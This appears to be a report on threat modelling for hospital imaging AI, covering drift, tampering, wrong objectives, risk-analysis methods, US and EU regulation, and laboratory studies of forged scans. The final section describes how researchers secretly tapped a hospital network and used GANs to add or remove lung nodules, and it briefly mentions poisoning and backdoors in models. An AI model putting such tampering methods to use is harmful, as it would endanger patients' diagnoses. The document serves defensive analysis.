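# Threat modelling for deployed medical imaging AI: drift, tampering and wrong objectives

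## How imaging AI runs in a hospital, and three ways it can fail

Medical imaging AI is software that detects, measures or prioritises findings on X-rays, CT, MRI and other scans. Most of it assists radiologists, the doctors who read scans and write the reports that other doctors act on. For example, one product outlines lung nodules, and another moves scans with a suspected bleed to the top of the reading list. A product that passed its maker's tests can still fail in a particular hospital. A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with the system, how it could happen, what harm it could cause and which control addresses it. All formal methods for producing one require a plain description of where a scan goes and who can access or change it on the way.

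The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale and publishes a list of those that contain AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations on the list up to the end of 2025, including 331 from that year. Radiology accounted for 1,094, or 76.5%. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, found the same totals. Each row is an authorisation, so a product that was updated and resubmitted can appear more than once. Among the radiology devices that Lee and Youn could sort by type of scan, CT was the most common (200 of 629). ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical equipment, reported that the overall total had passed 1,600 by December 2026, but gave no figure for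 radiology in its press release.

An authorisation permits the sale of a device but does not show that hospitals use it or that patients benefit from it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for studies of the devices cleared by early December 2025 and found only three devices that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

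### From scanner to report

Since February 2023, the Mater Misericordiae University Hospital in Dublin has used a commercial cloud-based tool from the company Aidoc to screen chest CT scans taken with contrast dye for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, including scans that doctors ordered for some other reason. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O’Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) evaluates how well the tool works on those scans.

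The first step is acquisition, in which the radiographer picks a protocol, a stored recipe for the scan. Dublin's plain chest protocol uses 70 mL of contrast and a delay of 35 seconds. The protocol for chest, abdomen and pelvis has a delay of 75 seconds, by which time much of the contrast has moved from the arteries to the veins. The delay affects how brightly the lung arteries stand out, and so how visible a clot is. Radiologists and physicists can rewrite these protocols, and the scanner's maker can change the images with a software update that alters how the machine produces them from raw measurements.

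The scanner then writes the images as files in DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images and the data attached to them. A DICOM file holds the pixels and a set of numbered fields called tags, such as the patient's identity, the scanner's name and a description of the study. The scanner fills in some tags, staff fill in others, and later software can also write to them. The screening system in *Implementation of Fully Automated AI-Integrated System for Body Composition Assessment*, for example, adds height and weight to the metadata.

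Next, a router sends copies onward according to those tags. One copy goes to the PACS, the archive where the hospital stores scans and radiologists open them. Another may go to an AI server. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (Hawkins, Olson and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules used at the University of California, San Francisco. To reach the liver model there, a file had to be a CT image, come from one of a set of pilot scanners, and carry the study description "ABDOMEN FOR LIVER DONOR WITH CONTRAST". If the description is reworded, the model may never receive the scan. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that a changed series description at the Mayo Clinic cut one model's weekly runs to zero. Some systems rely less on labels. The Aidoc software in the trial protocol *Artificial intelligence to improve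 the detection and risk stratification* identifies the anatomy from the image itself.

The IT staff and vendor engineers who maintain the routing have considerable influence over which patients' scans the AI analyses. In Dublin, the tool never analysed 1,179 of 5,523 eligible scans (21.3%). Coverage was lowest for CT scans of the coronary arteries (38% analysed) and of the aortic arch and neck arteries (35%). O'Herlihy and colleagues trace most of the gap to a local fault in routing and series selection, which the hospital corrected near the end of the study. They could not establish a cause for the remaining scan types. The unanalysed scans included those of three patients with clots.

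The model on the AI server turns the images into a result. If the model is locked, its parameters stay fixed until the maker releases a new version, so only the maker should change it. Server administrators could still replace the model or change its settings. In San Francisco, the servers sit behind the clinical firewall and engineers log in through a gateway machine. With a cloud service like Dublin's, the vendor and whoever hosts its servers may also have access.

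The result usually comes back as another DICOM object. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* lists the forms: a mask (a second image whose pixel values mark the finding), a presentation state that specifies what the viewing software draws over the scan, a segmentation that outlines a structure, or a structured report that holds measurements as data. PACS viewers support these unevenly, according to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and some systems use a flat picture of the result instead. Any person or program with permission to write to the archive could add or replace such an object.

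Scans can drop out at each stage before an AI result reaches the radiologist. Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues (2024), in *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, followed a tool that screened abdominal CTs for fatty liver at the University of Pennsylvania for 60 days. Billing codes marked 3,178 scans as potentially eligible. The archive transferred 2,697 of these to the AI server, which rejected 1,706 after checking slice thickness, and the model ran on the remaining 991. Results for 784 scans reached the PACS and the reporting software, and network errors lost the rest in batches. A radiologist who sees no AI result on a scan has no easy way to tell whether the server deliberately rejected the scan or a network error lost the result.

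The last steps are display and decision. PACS administrators choose which series appear and in what layout. A priority score, as in *Bringing AI to the clinic*, can change the order in which radiologists read the day's scans, so an error that moves one patient up delays another. In Dublin, an alert appears on a trainee radiologist's desktop with a coloured map over the suspect area. The trainee classes the alert as true, false or indeterminate. A true alert leads to same-day review, and an indeterminate one leads to a dedicated CT of the lung arteries.

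At this point, a human can overrule everything upstream but may fail to do so. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), writing for five radiology societies in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. They expect fatigue and short staffing to make it worse. Radiologists do not simply defer to AI, though. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, found frequent disagreement between an FDA-cleared nodule tool and radiologists' reports.

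### Drift, tampering and wrong objectives

Drift is a change after deployment in the scans, the patients or the link between image and disease that can alter how well a model works. It can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. *Non-contrast photon counting computed tomography of the head* compares patients scanned in the two weeks before and the two weeks after a software update that introduced a new correction for stray radiation and was meant to improve the images. The study did not test any AI, but a model reading that scanner's output would have received differently processed images after the update.

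Tampering occurs when an adversary deliberately alters a scan, its metadata, a model or an output without authorisation. In a hypothetical case, someone with write access to the PACS paints healthy lung over a tumour before the AI or the radiologist opens the scan.

A wrong objective is a training target, label or threshold that differs from the clinical goal because of a design choice. Brady and colleagues say developers often make the mistake of building around the technology and datasets at hand instead of starting from a clinical need. The Dublin tool shows how hard the mismatch can be to spot. Its target is a clot on the image, while the clinical goal is presumably fewer deaths and less illness from clots, without needless blood thinners, which cause bleeding. After the tool arrived, reports of incidental clots in the segmental arteries, which are fairly small branches, rose from 4 in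 4,888 scans to 23 in 5,523. Across both periods, 40 of the 52 patients with any incidental clot had their treatment changed at once. O'Herlihy and colleagues point out that no trials have settled whether such patients need treating. If many of the extra patients don't, a tool that found every clot would meet its target but still have the wrong objective.

These causes can look identical from the outside. Suppose a hospital's nodule tool helped to find forty lung cancers last year and twenty-five this year. A new scanner setting may have blurred small nodules, which is drift. Fewer smokers may have come for scans, which is also drift, but in that case there were fewer cancers to find and the tool is fine. Someone may have tampered with the system by altering scans or deleting the tool's marks. Or the maker may have released a version with a higher threshold because customers complained about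 false alarms, so the tool now misses more early cancers. An objective that was wrong from the start is harder to notice, since it can cause a steady shortfall rather than a drop. Ordinary faults can also cause missed findings. The Dublin routing error left scans with clots unflagged, although it involved no adversary, change in the patients or misjudged target.

The cause of a failure matters because each cause needs a different remedy. Retraining a model on a new scanner's images may correct drift, but retraining it on forged images makes things worse. Two simple checks help narrow down the cause. The hospital can count how many eligible scans reached the model, which reveals routing faults. It can also rerun the model on a trusted copy of last year's scans. A locked model should reproduce last year's outputs. If it doesn't, somebody has changed the model, its settings or the software around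 it. If it does, the cause is in the current inputs or in what happens to the results afterwards. Neither check will detect an objective that was wrong from the start, so someone also has to compare the outputs with patient outcomes.

### How a locked model loses accuracy

A locked model is a fixed function from images to scores. Its accuracy is an average over the patients the hospital scans, so a different mix of patients can change the accuracy even though the function stays the same.

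Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags. In Dublin, the tool analysed 32 scans with incidental clots and flagged 21, a sensitivity of 65.6%. Sensitivity falls to 60% if the three clots on unanalysed scans are counted as misses. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the tool leaves unflagged. It was 99.9%, with six false alarms. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It was 77.8%, as 21 of the 27 flags were correct.

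The reference standard, the best available answer for judging the tool, was the radiologist's report. A clot that both the radiologist and the tool missed therefore doesn't count as a miss, so true sensitivity is probably lower. Overall accuracy was 99.6%, only slightly better than the 99.3% a tool would have scored by never flagging anyone.

Write $X$ for the image and $Y$ for whether the patient has the disease. Drift can then take three forms.

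**Changed images.** The same disease produces different pixels, so $P(X \mid Y)$ changes. This is called acquisition shift when the cause is a new scanner, setting or software version. The Dublin tool caught 7 of 9 clots on scans timed for the late arterial phase and 9 of 16 on scans timed for the venous phase. If those rates held, a hospital that moved its scans from the earlier timing to the later one would lose about 20 percentage points of sensitivity, even though the tool had not changed. But O’Herlihy and colleagues say their study was too small to compare phases, so the gap is only a lead to follow up.

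**A changed link between image and diagnosis.** $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the correct answer for the same image is now different. Cook and colleagues call this concept drift and list it separately from data drift. In early 2020, hazy patches in both lungs came to suggest COVID-19, which no earlier model had as a label. A guideline can have the same effect by redefining which nodules count as suspicious.

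**Changed disease frequency.** $P(Y)$ changes, while diseased and healthy patients each look as they did before. (By Bayes' rule this shifts $P(Y \mid X)$ too, so the forms overlap. Concept drift is best kept for cases where the link would have changed even at constant frequency.) Sensitivity and specificity can hold perfectly steady here while the flags become much less trustworthy. With $\pi$ for the frequency of disease,

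$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 of the sick patients and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so half of its flags are correct. If the disease's frequency then falls from 10% to 1%, the same model, with no change to its parameters, flags 9 of the 10 sick patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Only 9 of its 108 flags, or about 8%, are now correct.

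Switching the tool on in another part of the hospital can also cause a shift like this. O'Herlihy and colleagues found incidental clots in 1.09% of inpatient scans and 0.21% of outpatient ones. Using the formula with those frequencies and the tool's measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate, about 84% of its flags would be right on the wards and about 50% in the outpatient clinic. This assumes that the sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in both groups, which the study did not report.

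## Threat models drawn up by analysis

A hospital can predict the extra false alarms an imaging tool will raise in its outpatient clinic before it switches the tool on there. Threat modelling by analysis extends this kind of forecast to the whole system. People who know the scanners, the network, the model and the clinic use a diagram to work out what could go wrong. They can start before the tool goes live because they don't need an attack or an accident to study.

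### The procedure

The details vary between methods, but most teams go through six steps.

1. Draw the data flow. Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, use a common notation with four symbols: a process (software that works on data), a data store, a data flow and an external entity (a person or outside service). For a lung-nodule detector, the router and the AI server are processes, the PACS is a data store, each transfer is a data flow and the radiologist is an external entity.
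2. List the assets and mark the trust boundaries. Assets are the things worth protecting, such as scans, the model file, its alert threshold and the logs. A trust boundary is a line on the diagram between parts that different people can reach, for example between the hospital network and a vendor's cloud.
3. List the threats to each part of the diagram.
4. Rate how likely each threat is and how much harm it could do.
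5. Give each threat a control, and give each control a named owner.
6. Revise the analysis after every change, such as a new scanner, a new model version or a new clinic.

The second step can cause the third to miss threats. Jaal and Bahsi assume that any part of the system that exchanges nothing across a boundary is secure, so they skip it. A hospital that draws a single boundary around its whole network would never examine the link between scanner and PACS, even though anyone with a stolen staff password is already inside that boundary.

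### STRIDE

For the third step, many security teams use STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft developed for software. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat.

| Category | Meaning | Imaging example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or machine | A laptop on the hospital network sends scans to the AI server under a CT scanner's name. |
| Tampering | Altering data or software without permission | Someone edits the slice-thickness tag so that the AI server rejects the scan. |
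| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record can prove | An engineer raises the alert threshold through a shared login and later denies it. |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to it | An outsider copies named scans on their way to a cloud service. |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Thousands of junk scans fill the queue, and the alert for a brain bleed arrives hours late. |
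| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more access than one was given | A vendor's read-only support account acquires the right to overwrite results in the PACS. |

The categories that apply depend on the symbol. For a process, the analyst considers all six. For a data store, the analyst considers tampering, repudiation, disclosure and denial of service, and for a data flow, tampering, disclosure and denial of service. For an external entity, the analyst considers only spoofing and repudiation.

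The symbol used for a component in a data flow diagram affects which threats analysts consider. Jaal and Bahsi criticise earlier studies for drawing the AI model as an external entity, because analysts then never consider tampering with the model. Their own diagram shows the place where models are kept as a data store. A hospital that buys a cloud product could easily repeat the mistake by drawing the vendor's service as a single external entity.

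### Three published analyses

Jaal and Bahsi tried their version of STRIDE on a remote-monitoring system, not an imaging one. Sensors measure a patient's blood sugar, heart rate and oxygen level, a phone app relays the readings to a medical institution, and a model there makes predictions for staff and patients. Their data flow diagram of the system has 2 external entities, 10 processes, 2 data stores and 25 data flows.

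They found 18 threats in the parts that concern the model. Eight were specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. The other ten were conventional, such as eavesdropping on patient data. Attacks often combine the two kinds, since an attacker who wants to feed the model altered inputs may first have to break into the network that carries them.

Four experts from the researchers' own professional networks reviewed the list of threats. All four agreed that the listed threats were relevant, but they suggested additions, including insiders, human error, physical attacks and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model). The review therefore supports including the listed threats but doesn't show that the list is complete. Jaal and Bahsi left rating the threats and choosing controls to later work.

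*Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is closer to a hospital's needs. It describes an imaginary radiology practice that uses AI to look for osteoporosis, a loss of bone density, on X-rays. The radiologist enters the patient's details, and a computer sends the image, age, sex and body mass index to a model on a cloud server. The model returns a probability of disease, which the radiologist considers alongside the image.

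ENISA rated the need for integrity (data that nobody has corrupted) as critical. It rated the need for availability as low, because a radiologist can read the X-rays without the AI for a few days. A hospital that uses AI to decide which suspected bleeds a doctor sees first might rate availability higher.

The agency listed 13 threats. Five are security threats, including a break-in to the diagnostic system, "evasion" (small changes to an image that mislead the model) and poisoning by a radiologist who mislabels training images, perhaps for fear of being replaced by AI. Most of the other eight, such as keeping patient data for too long, are based on data-protection law.

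ENISA then described 29 controls and, usefully, the drawbacks of many of them. A larger training set makes poisoning harder but leaves more patient data to steal. Security updates fix vulnerabilities but can make the diagnostic system malfunction. Some of the advice is weak, though. ENISA recommends defensive distillation, a way of training a model to resist altered images, although Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had shown by 2017 that stronger attacks defeat it.

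The ratings are harder to use. ENISA rates severity on a four-level scale but has no scale for likelihood, so a practice can't tell from the analysis which threat to tackle first. Permanent injury to a patient, a lawsuit and damage to the practice's reputation are all rated "high". ENISA also argues that a wrong output does less harm because the radiologist makes the final decision. That is true only to the extent that radiologists catch the errors, and ENISA itself warns elsewhere of automation bias.

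Neither analysis starts from a record of real attacks. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) is based on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE. It extracts 1,214 records, dated 2017 to 2024, of techniques used by 44 hacking groups, malware families and campaigns known to have targeted healthcare. The records cover 333 different techniques.

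Rahi and colleagues then matched these techniques to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, and sorted them across five parts of a clinical AI system, including the training data, the interface through which other software queries the model, and the supply chain for model files. MITRE publishes 33 links between the two catalogues. Rahi and colleagues inferred the rest by matching the attacker's general aim, and they say these links are weaker.

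For imaging, the most useful finding may be that 12 of the 44 used valid accounts (working logins). In the logs, their activity looks like staff activity. Someone with a PACS administrator's password could alter a scan without knowing anything about machine learning.

But this is still an inference about clinical AI, because Rahi and colleagues report no attack on such a system. They also acknowledge that the effects would differ, since a stolen login on an ordinary hospital system leads to a data breach, while one on a model platform could lead to worse diagnoses that nobody connects to a break-in. Some of their counts also disagree. For example, they give the number using the Windows command shell as 11 of the 44 in the text but 17 in a table. The paper is more useful as evidence that attackers already have ways into hospital systems than as a guide to which techniques are most common.

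### Accidents and design errors

An analyst using STRIDE looks for an attacker. There is no attacker when a scanner update smooths small nodules out of the image, or when a model's maker trains it on the wrong label.

ENISA's list of 13 threats has no entry for models failing without an attacker, although its analysts evidently knew that this could happen. The list omits drift, but the agency recommends monitoring the model's accuracy and retraining it when accuracy falls. Its summary also includes a control to make the model resilient to real conditions, and pairs it with "failure or malfunction", a threat that is not on the original list.

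Safety engineers have older methods for such failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team takes each part of a system, lists the ways it can fail and traces the causes and effects. The team commonly scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity ($S$), frequency of occurrence ($O$) and difficulty of detection ($D$), and multiplies the scores into a risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D.$$

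Suppose a radiographer's new protocol produces slices too thick to show small nodules. A team might score this 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 256. A crashed AI server might score 4, 5 and 2, which multiply to 40. Its detection score is low because everyone notices the crash quickly. The detection score is valuable for imaging AI because so many of the failures are silent. The product is only a rough guide, because the scores are ranks and an 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 4. Jaal and Bahsi also consider FMEA complex to apply, especially for IT and security staff who are unfamiliar with safety concepts.

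ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, adds probability. It defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. A maker can split the probability into two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P_1 \times P_2,$$

where $P_1$ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and $P_2$ is the probability that it then leads to harm. If the tool and the radiologist both overlook a cancer on 1 scan in 1,000, and the delay makes treatment less effective in a fifth of those cases, the harm occurs on 1 scan in 5,000. The maker compares the risk with a limit it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the maker should change the design where it can, then add safeguards such as alarms, and rely on warnings to users only for what remains. After release, it has to collect reports from the field and revise the estimates.

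This arithmetic doesn't work well for attacks. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) holds that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a cyber incident from historical data or modelling. It tells makers to assess exploitability instead, meaning how readily an attacker could use a weakness. It also recommends assessing safety and security separately, with a method for passing the security results to the safety assessment.

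System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, covers harm that occurs even when every part works as designed. A team starts with the losses it wants to prevent and maps who or what controls what. It then examines each control action for four problems: the action is missing, it happens when it shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon.

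For a nodule detector, one such action is placing a mark that prompts the radiologist to order a follow-up scan. The detector may fail to mark a cancer, mark a harmless scar or display a mark after the radiologist has signed the report. The team also looks for causes in the surrounding organisation. For example, after months of correct marks, radiologists may search the unmarked parts of the lung less carefully. An FMEA that examines the system part by part could easily miss this because no part has failed.

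### Specification, robustness and assurance

AI safety researchers often sort problems under these three headings, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) applies them to medicine. The review's cases are hypothetical, so it offers a way to think about failures but does not measure them.

Specification concerns what the system is for. Winkler and colleagues separate the ideal specification (what the designer wants) from the design specification (what the designer builds) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Their example is a tool that looks for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament on knee MRI. If training rewards the tool for finding the bright signal that an injured ligament produces, it may report a tear of the posterior ligament as an anterior one. This is a wrong objective because training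 rewards something other than what the designer wanted.

Robustness is resistance to disturbance. Metal left from an earlier operation distorts a knee MRI, and an attacker can distort one on purpose. Winkler and colleagues want the tool to detect abnormal images and flag them for human review, but they warn that too many flags cause alarm fatigue.

Assurance means that people can monitor and understand the system. In the knee example, the tool would also list the diagnostic signs behind its answer.

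The headings are a useful check that a threat model covers more than attacks, but they are too coarse to replace a threat model. The robustness heading covers both drift and tampering, which a hospital would respond to differently.

### A worked example

The table below covers an imagined hospital where a locked model marks nodules on chest CT and a radiologist reads every scan with the marks visible. Likelihood (L) runs from 1 (very rare) to 5 (several times a year), and harm (H) runs from 1 (inconvenience) to 5 (a death). The ratings are illustrative and are not based on any study.

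| Threat | Cause | Path to harm | How staff would notice | Control | Person responsible | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: blurred nodules | A scanner update smooths the images | The tool misses small cancers, and treatment starts late | Marks per 100 scans fall on that scanner only | Rerun a set of test scans before the update goes live | CT physicist | 4 | 4 |
| Drift: fewer cancers | The hospital extends the tool to lower-risk patients | More marks are false, so patients have needless follow-up scans | Radiologists reject a larger share of marks | Recalculate positive predictive value for each patient group | Lead chest radiologist | 3 | 2 |
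| Tampering: forged scan | An intruder with a stolen login paints over a nodule in the PACS | The tool and the radiologist both miss the cancer | A digital signature no longer matches the file | Sign scans at the scanner and require a second login factor | PACS administrator | 1 | 5 |
| Tampering: altered model | An intruder replaces the model file on the AI server | The tool misses cancers across the hospital | Trusted old scans produce new outputs | Restrict write access and check the file daily | AI server administrator | 1 | 5 |
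| Tampering: forged result | A compromised account writes a false "no nodules" result | The radiologist searches the scan less carefully | The PACS holds a result that the AI server never logged | Let only the AI server's account write results | Head of IT security | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong objective: label | The maker trained the model to copy radiologists' marks, not to find proven cancers | The tool overlooks the same subtle cancers that radiologists do | Biopsy and follow-up results disagree with the marks | Compare outputs with outcomes before purchase and each year | Lung cancer lead | 3 | 4 |
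| Wrong objective: threshold | A new version has a higher threshold, to reduce complaints about false alarms | The tool stops marking some early cancers | The new version misses known cancers on old scans | Approve the threshold before installing a version | Chair of the AI committee | 3 | 4 |
| Ordinary fault: routing | Someone renames a scan series | Scans never reach the tool | Fewer scans are analysed than were eligible | Compare the two counts every week | Imaging IT lead | 4 | 3 |

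A team using only STRIDE would probably have stopped at the three tampering rows. The rows also affect one another. If the IT department installs an urgent security patch on a scanner, the patch closes one route for intruders but may change the images, so the physicist should rerun the test scans after security patches too.

Some controls depend on information that only the maker has. For example, a hospital can't know which labels the maker used for training unless the maker discloses them, so it should ask before signing the contract.

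### What the law requires

In the United States, the maker has the main duty. Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new submissions for devices whose software can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after release and a list of the software components. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance of security.

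The FDA's non-binding guidance recommends a threat model that covers the device and everything connected to it, from the supply chain to the device's retirement. Makers should state their assumptions, and the FDA suggests assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay its traffic. Makers may choose their own threat-modelling method if they explain the choice.

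The current version of the FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance dates from 3 February 2026. The law firm DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes it as a minor update to match a new quality rule. That rule incorporates ISO 13485, a standard that requires makers to document how they manage risk. Drift and wrong objectives belong in that wider risk management process, since the cybersecurity guidance isn't meant to cover them.

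In the EU, the Medical Devices Regulation requires makers to manage risk throughout a device's life and to take information security into account in their software. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 9 requires the provider to identify and analyse foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep doing so while the system is in use. Article 15 requires protection against attacks such as poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. Together, the two articles come closer to covering all three classes of threat than the American cybersecurity guidance does.

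When lawmakers were changing the Act in 2026, the industry body MedTech Europe wanted the high-risk rules to apply to devices only through the existing device regulations rather than directly, according to its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026). The European Parliament had proposed a change in that direction, but the compromise of 7 May 2026 left it out, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports. Medical AI therefore remains high-risk, except for a narrow group of devices whose makers can certify them without an outside assessor. A nodule detector would not normally belong to that group.

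Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 gave makers of AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, more time to comply with the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act. The high-risk duties for these products now start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, the device regulation is the main source of the duty to analyse risks. It is less clear how the two sets of rules will fit together. According to Mondaq's analysis of the provisional deal, *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*, this was expected to depend partly on implementing acts, the detailed rules that follow a law.

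### How far the ratings can be trusted

By tracing a path from cause to harm, an analyst can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. In the worked table, the forged scan is rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for harm. Multiplying these gives a score of 5, which ties it for sixth place out of eight. An analyst who had just read about stolen hospital logins might rate its likelihood at 3, which would raise the score to 15 and move the forged scan to second place, ahead of both wrong objectives.

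Neither analyst could prove the other wrong from the diagram. The hospital can replace their guesses about drift and routing faults with counts from its own records within a few months. It probably has no known cases of forged scans to count, which could mean either that there have been none or that they went undetected.

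## Laboratory attacks on scans and models

Most of the evidence on tampering comes from experiments in which researchers play the attacker, for example to test whether a forged scan would get past a radiologist. The experiments differ mainly in how much access the attacker has. An intruder on the hospital network can change the scan itself. Someone who knows the model well can change its input so slightly that no human notices. An insider at the model's maker, or at a hospital that supplies the maker with data, can corrupt the training images or the model file. If the model can read language, an attacker may only need to put a sentence where the model will read it.

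None of the experiments described below attacked a product that the FDA had authorised. The targets were research models, general-purpose chatbots and radiologists.

### Adding and removing lung cancers

In the founding demonstration, *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues in Israel tested whether an outsider could access the scans in a working hospital, and whether software could then alter them to change the diagnosis without leaving visible traces.

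A hospital gave researchers permission to attack its radiology department. They waited one night until the cleaners opened the doors, then hid a small computer on the cable between the CT scanner's workstation and the PACS network. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could control it from a waiting room about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the images crossed the network twice. Both copies were readable, although one of the transfers nominally used encryption. Within ten minutes the device had also collected the logins of more than 27 staff. The researchers had started with only brief physical access and no password.

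Mirsky and colleagues forged the scans with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves until its images are hard to distinguish from real scans. Using a public set of 888 lung CT scans, they trained one GAN only on small blocks of lung that contained a nodule 10 to 16 mm wide, and another only on blocks with tiny benign nodules.

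To alter a scan, the software cuts out a block, blanks its centre and uses one of two generators to fill the gap to fit the surrounding tissue. The first was trained only on blocks with large nodules, so it fills the gap with one. The second fills it with nearly healthy lung. The software then adds matching image noise and pastes the block back. Everything outside the block remains the patient's own anatomy. The process needs no human operator, so malware could run it in the short time between the scan and the diagnosis.

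Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 70 altered scans and 30 authentic ones. Mirsky and colleagues also ran the scans through a research model that had won a $1 million lung cancer diagnosis contest in 2017. They had not tuned the forgeries against this model, so the attack required no knowledge of it.

The radiologists read the first 80 scans without knowing about the tampering. They diagnosed the 20 authentic scans correctly in 59 of 60 readings, so a lack of skill can't explain their errors on the others. They found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with the nodules removed. They judged that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist noticed anything odd, which was some noise at the site of one removal.

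The research model did no better. It found cancer in all 30 patients with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 with removed ones. (Mirsky and colleagues write that the attack succeeded against the AI every time, but their own table shows the four exceptions.)

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the forgeries in 20 more scans. According to the paper's introduction, the attack still succeeded for 60% of added cancers and 87% of removed ones, but the results section gives 70% and 90%. Both sets of figures suggest that the warning helped with added cancers but hardly at all with removals. The detailed counts are worse, with the three radiologists together recognising only 2 of 30 removals and raising 5 false alarms.

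This difference makes sense because a reader can inspect a fake nodule, while a removal leaves what looks like an ordinary patch of lung. It also makes removal the more dangerous attack. A patient with an added cancer will usually have more tests, and a biopsy would find no tumour, but a patient whose cancer was removed from the scan goes home untreated. Three readers and 20 scans are too few to establish exact rates, and the researchers never altered a real patient's scan on the live network.

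### Whether radiologists can spot newer fakes

Attackers no longer need to train their own networks. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MedForge* that image editors controlled by written instructions can now add lesions to real scans or remove existing ones. Their collection of these edits covers 19 diseases.

The largest recent reader study tested entirely synthetic X-rays. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that 17 radiologists from six countries examined 264 images, half of them fake. ChatGPT generated the fakes in the first set. The radiologists initially rated the images for technical quality without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% mentioned AI-generated images.

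Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they correctly sorted an average of 75% of them, with individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranging from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference. The fakes often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones and unusually clean fractures. The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, a report from the urgent-care journal JUCM. A fake fracture would therefore probably lead to the same diagnosis as a real one.

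The researchers also asked four language models to spot the fakes. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that GPT-4o, which had produced the images in the first set, classified 85.1% of that set correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 56.5%, barely better than chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% on chest X-rays from a different generator.

An attacker inside a PACS would probably start from a real X-ray, since a wholly invented one might not match the patient's earlier images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to this case in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. They had two commercial image models produce chest X-rays showing one of four conditions, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. The models received only a written description in half the attempts, and in the other half they also received a normal X-ray from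 another person of the same sex and similar age.

Four radiologists judged whether each image was real or fake. They caught 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the genuine images fake. The radiologists had fewer clues than they would have at work, because the images were square pictures without the data that accompanies a scan in a PACS. But they knew that some images were fake, which they would not expect at work.

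Even a modest false-alarm rate would make visual checks impractical. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 X-rays in an archive were fakes based on real images. At the rates that Wang and colleagues measured, radiologists would catch 34 of the fakes and flag about 7,600 genuine images as fake. Fewer than 1 in 200 flagged images would actually be fake. The real figures would differ because four-fifths of the images in the study were fake. Readers who expect no fakes would flag fewer images, but they would also miss more fakes.

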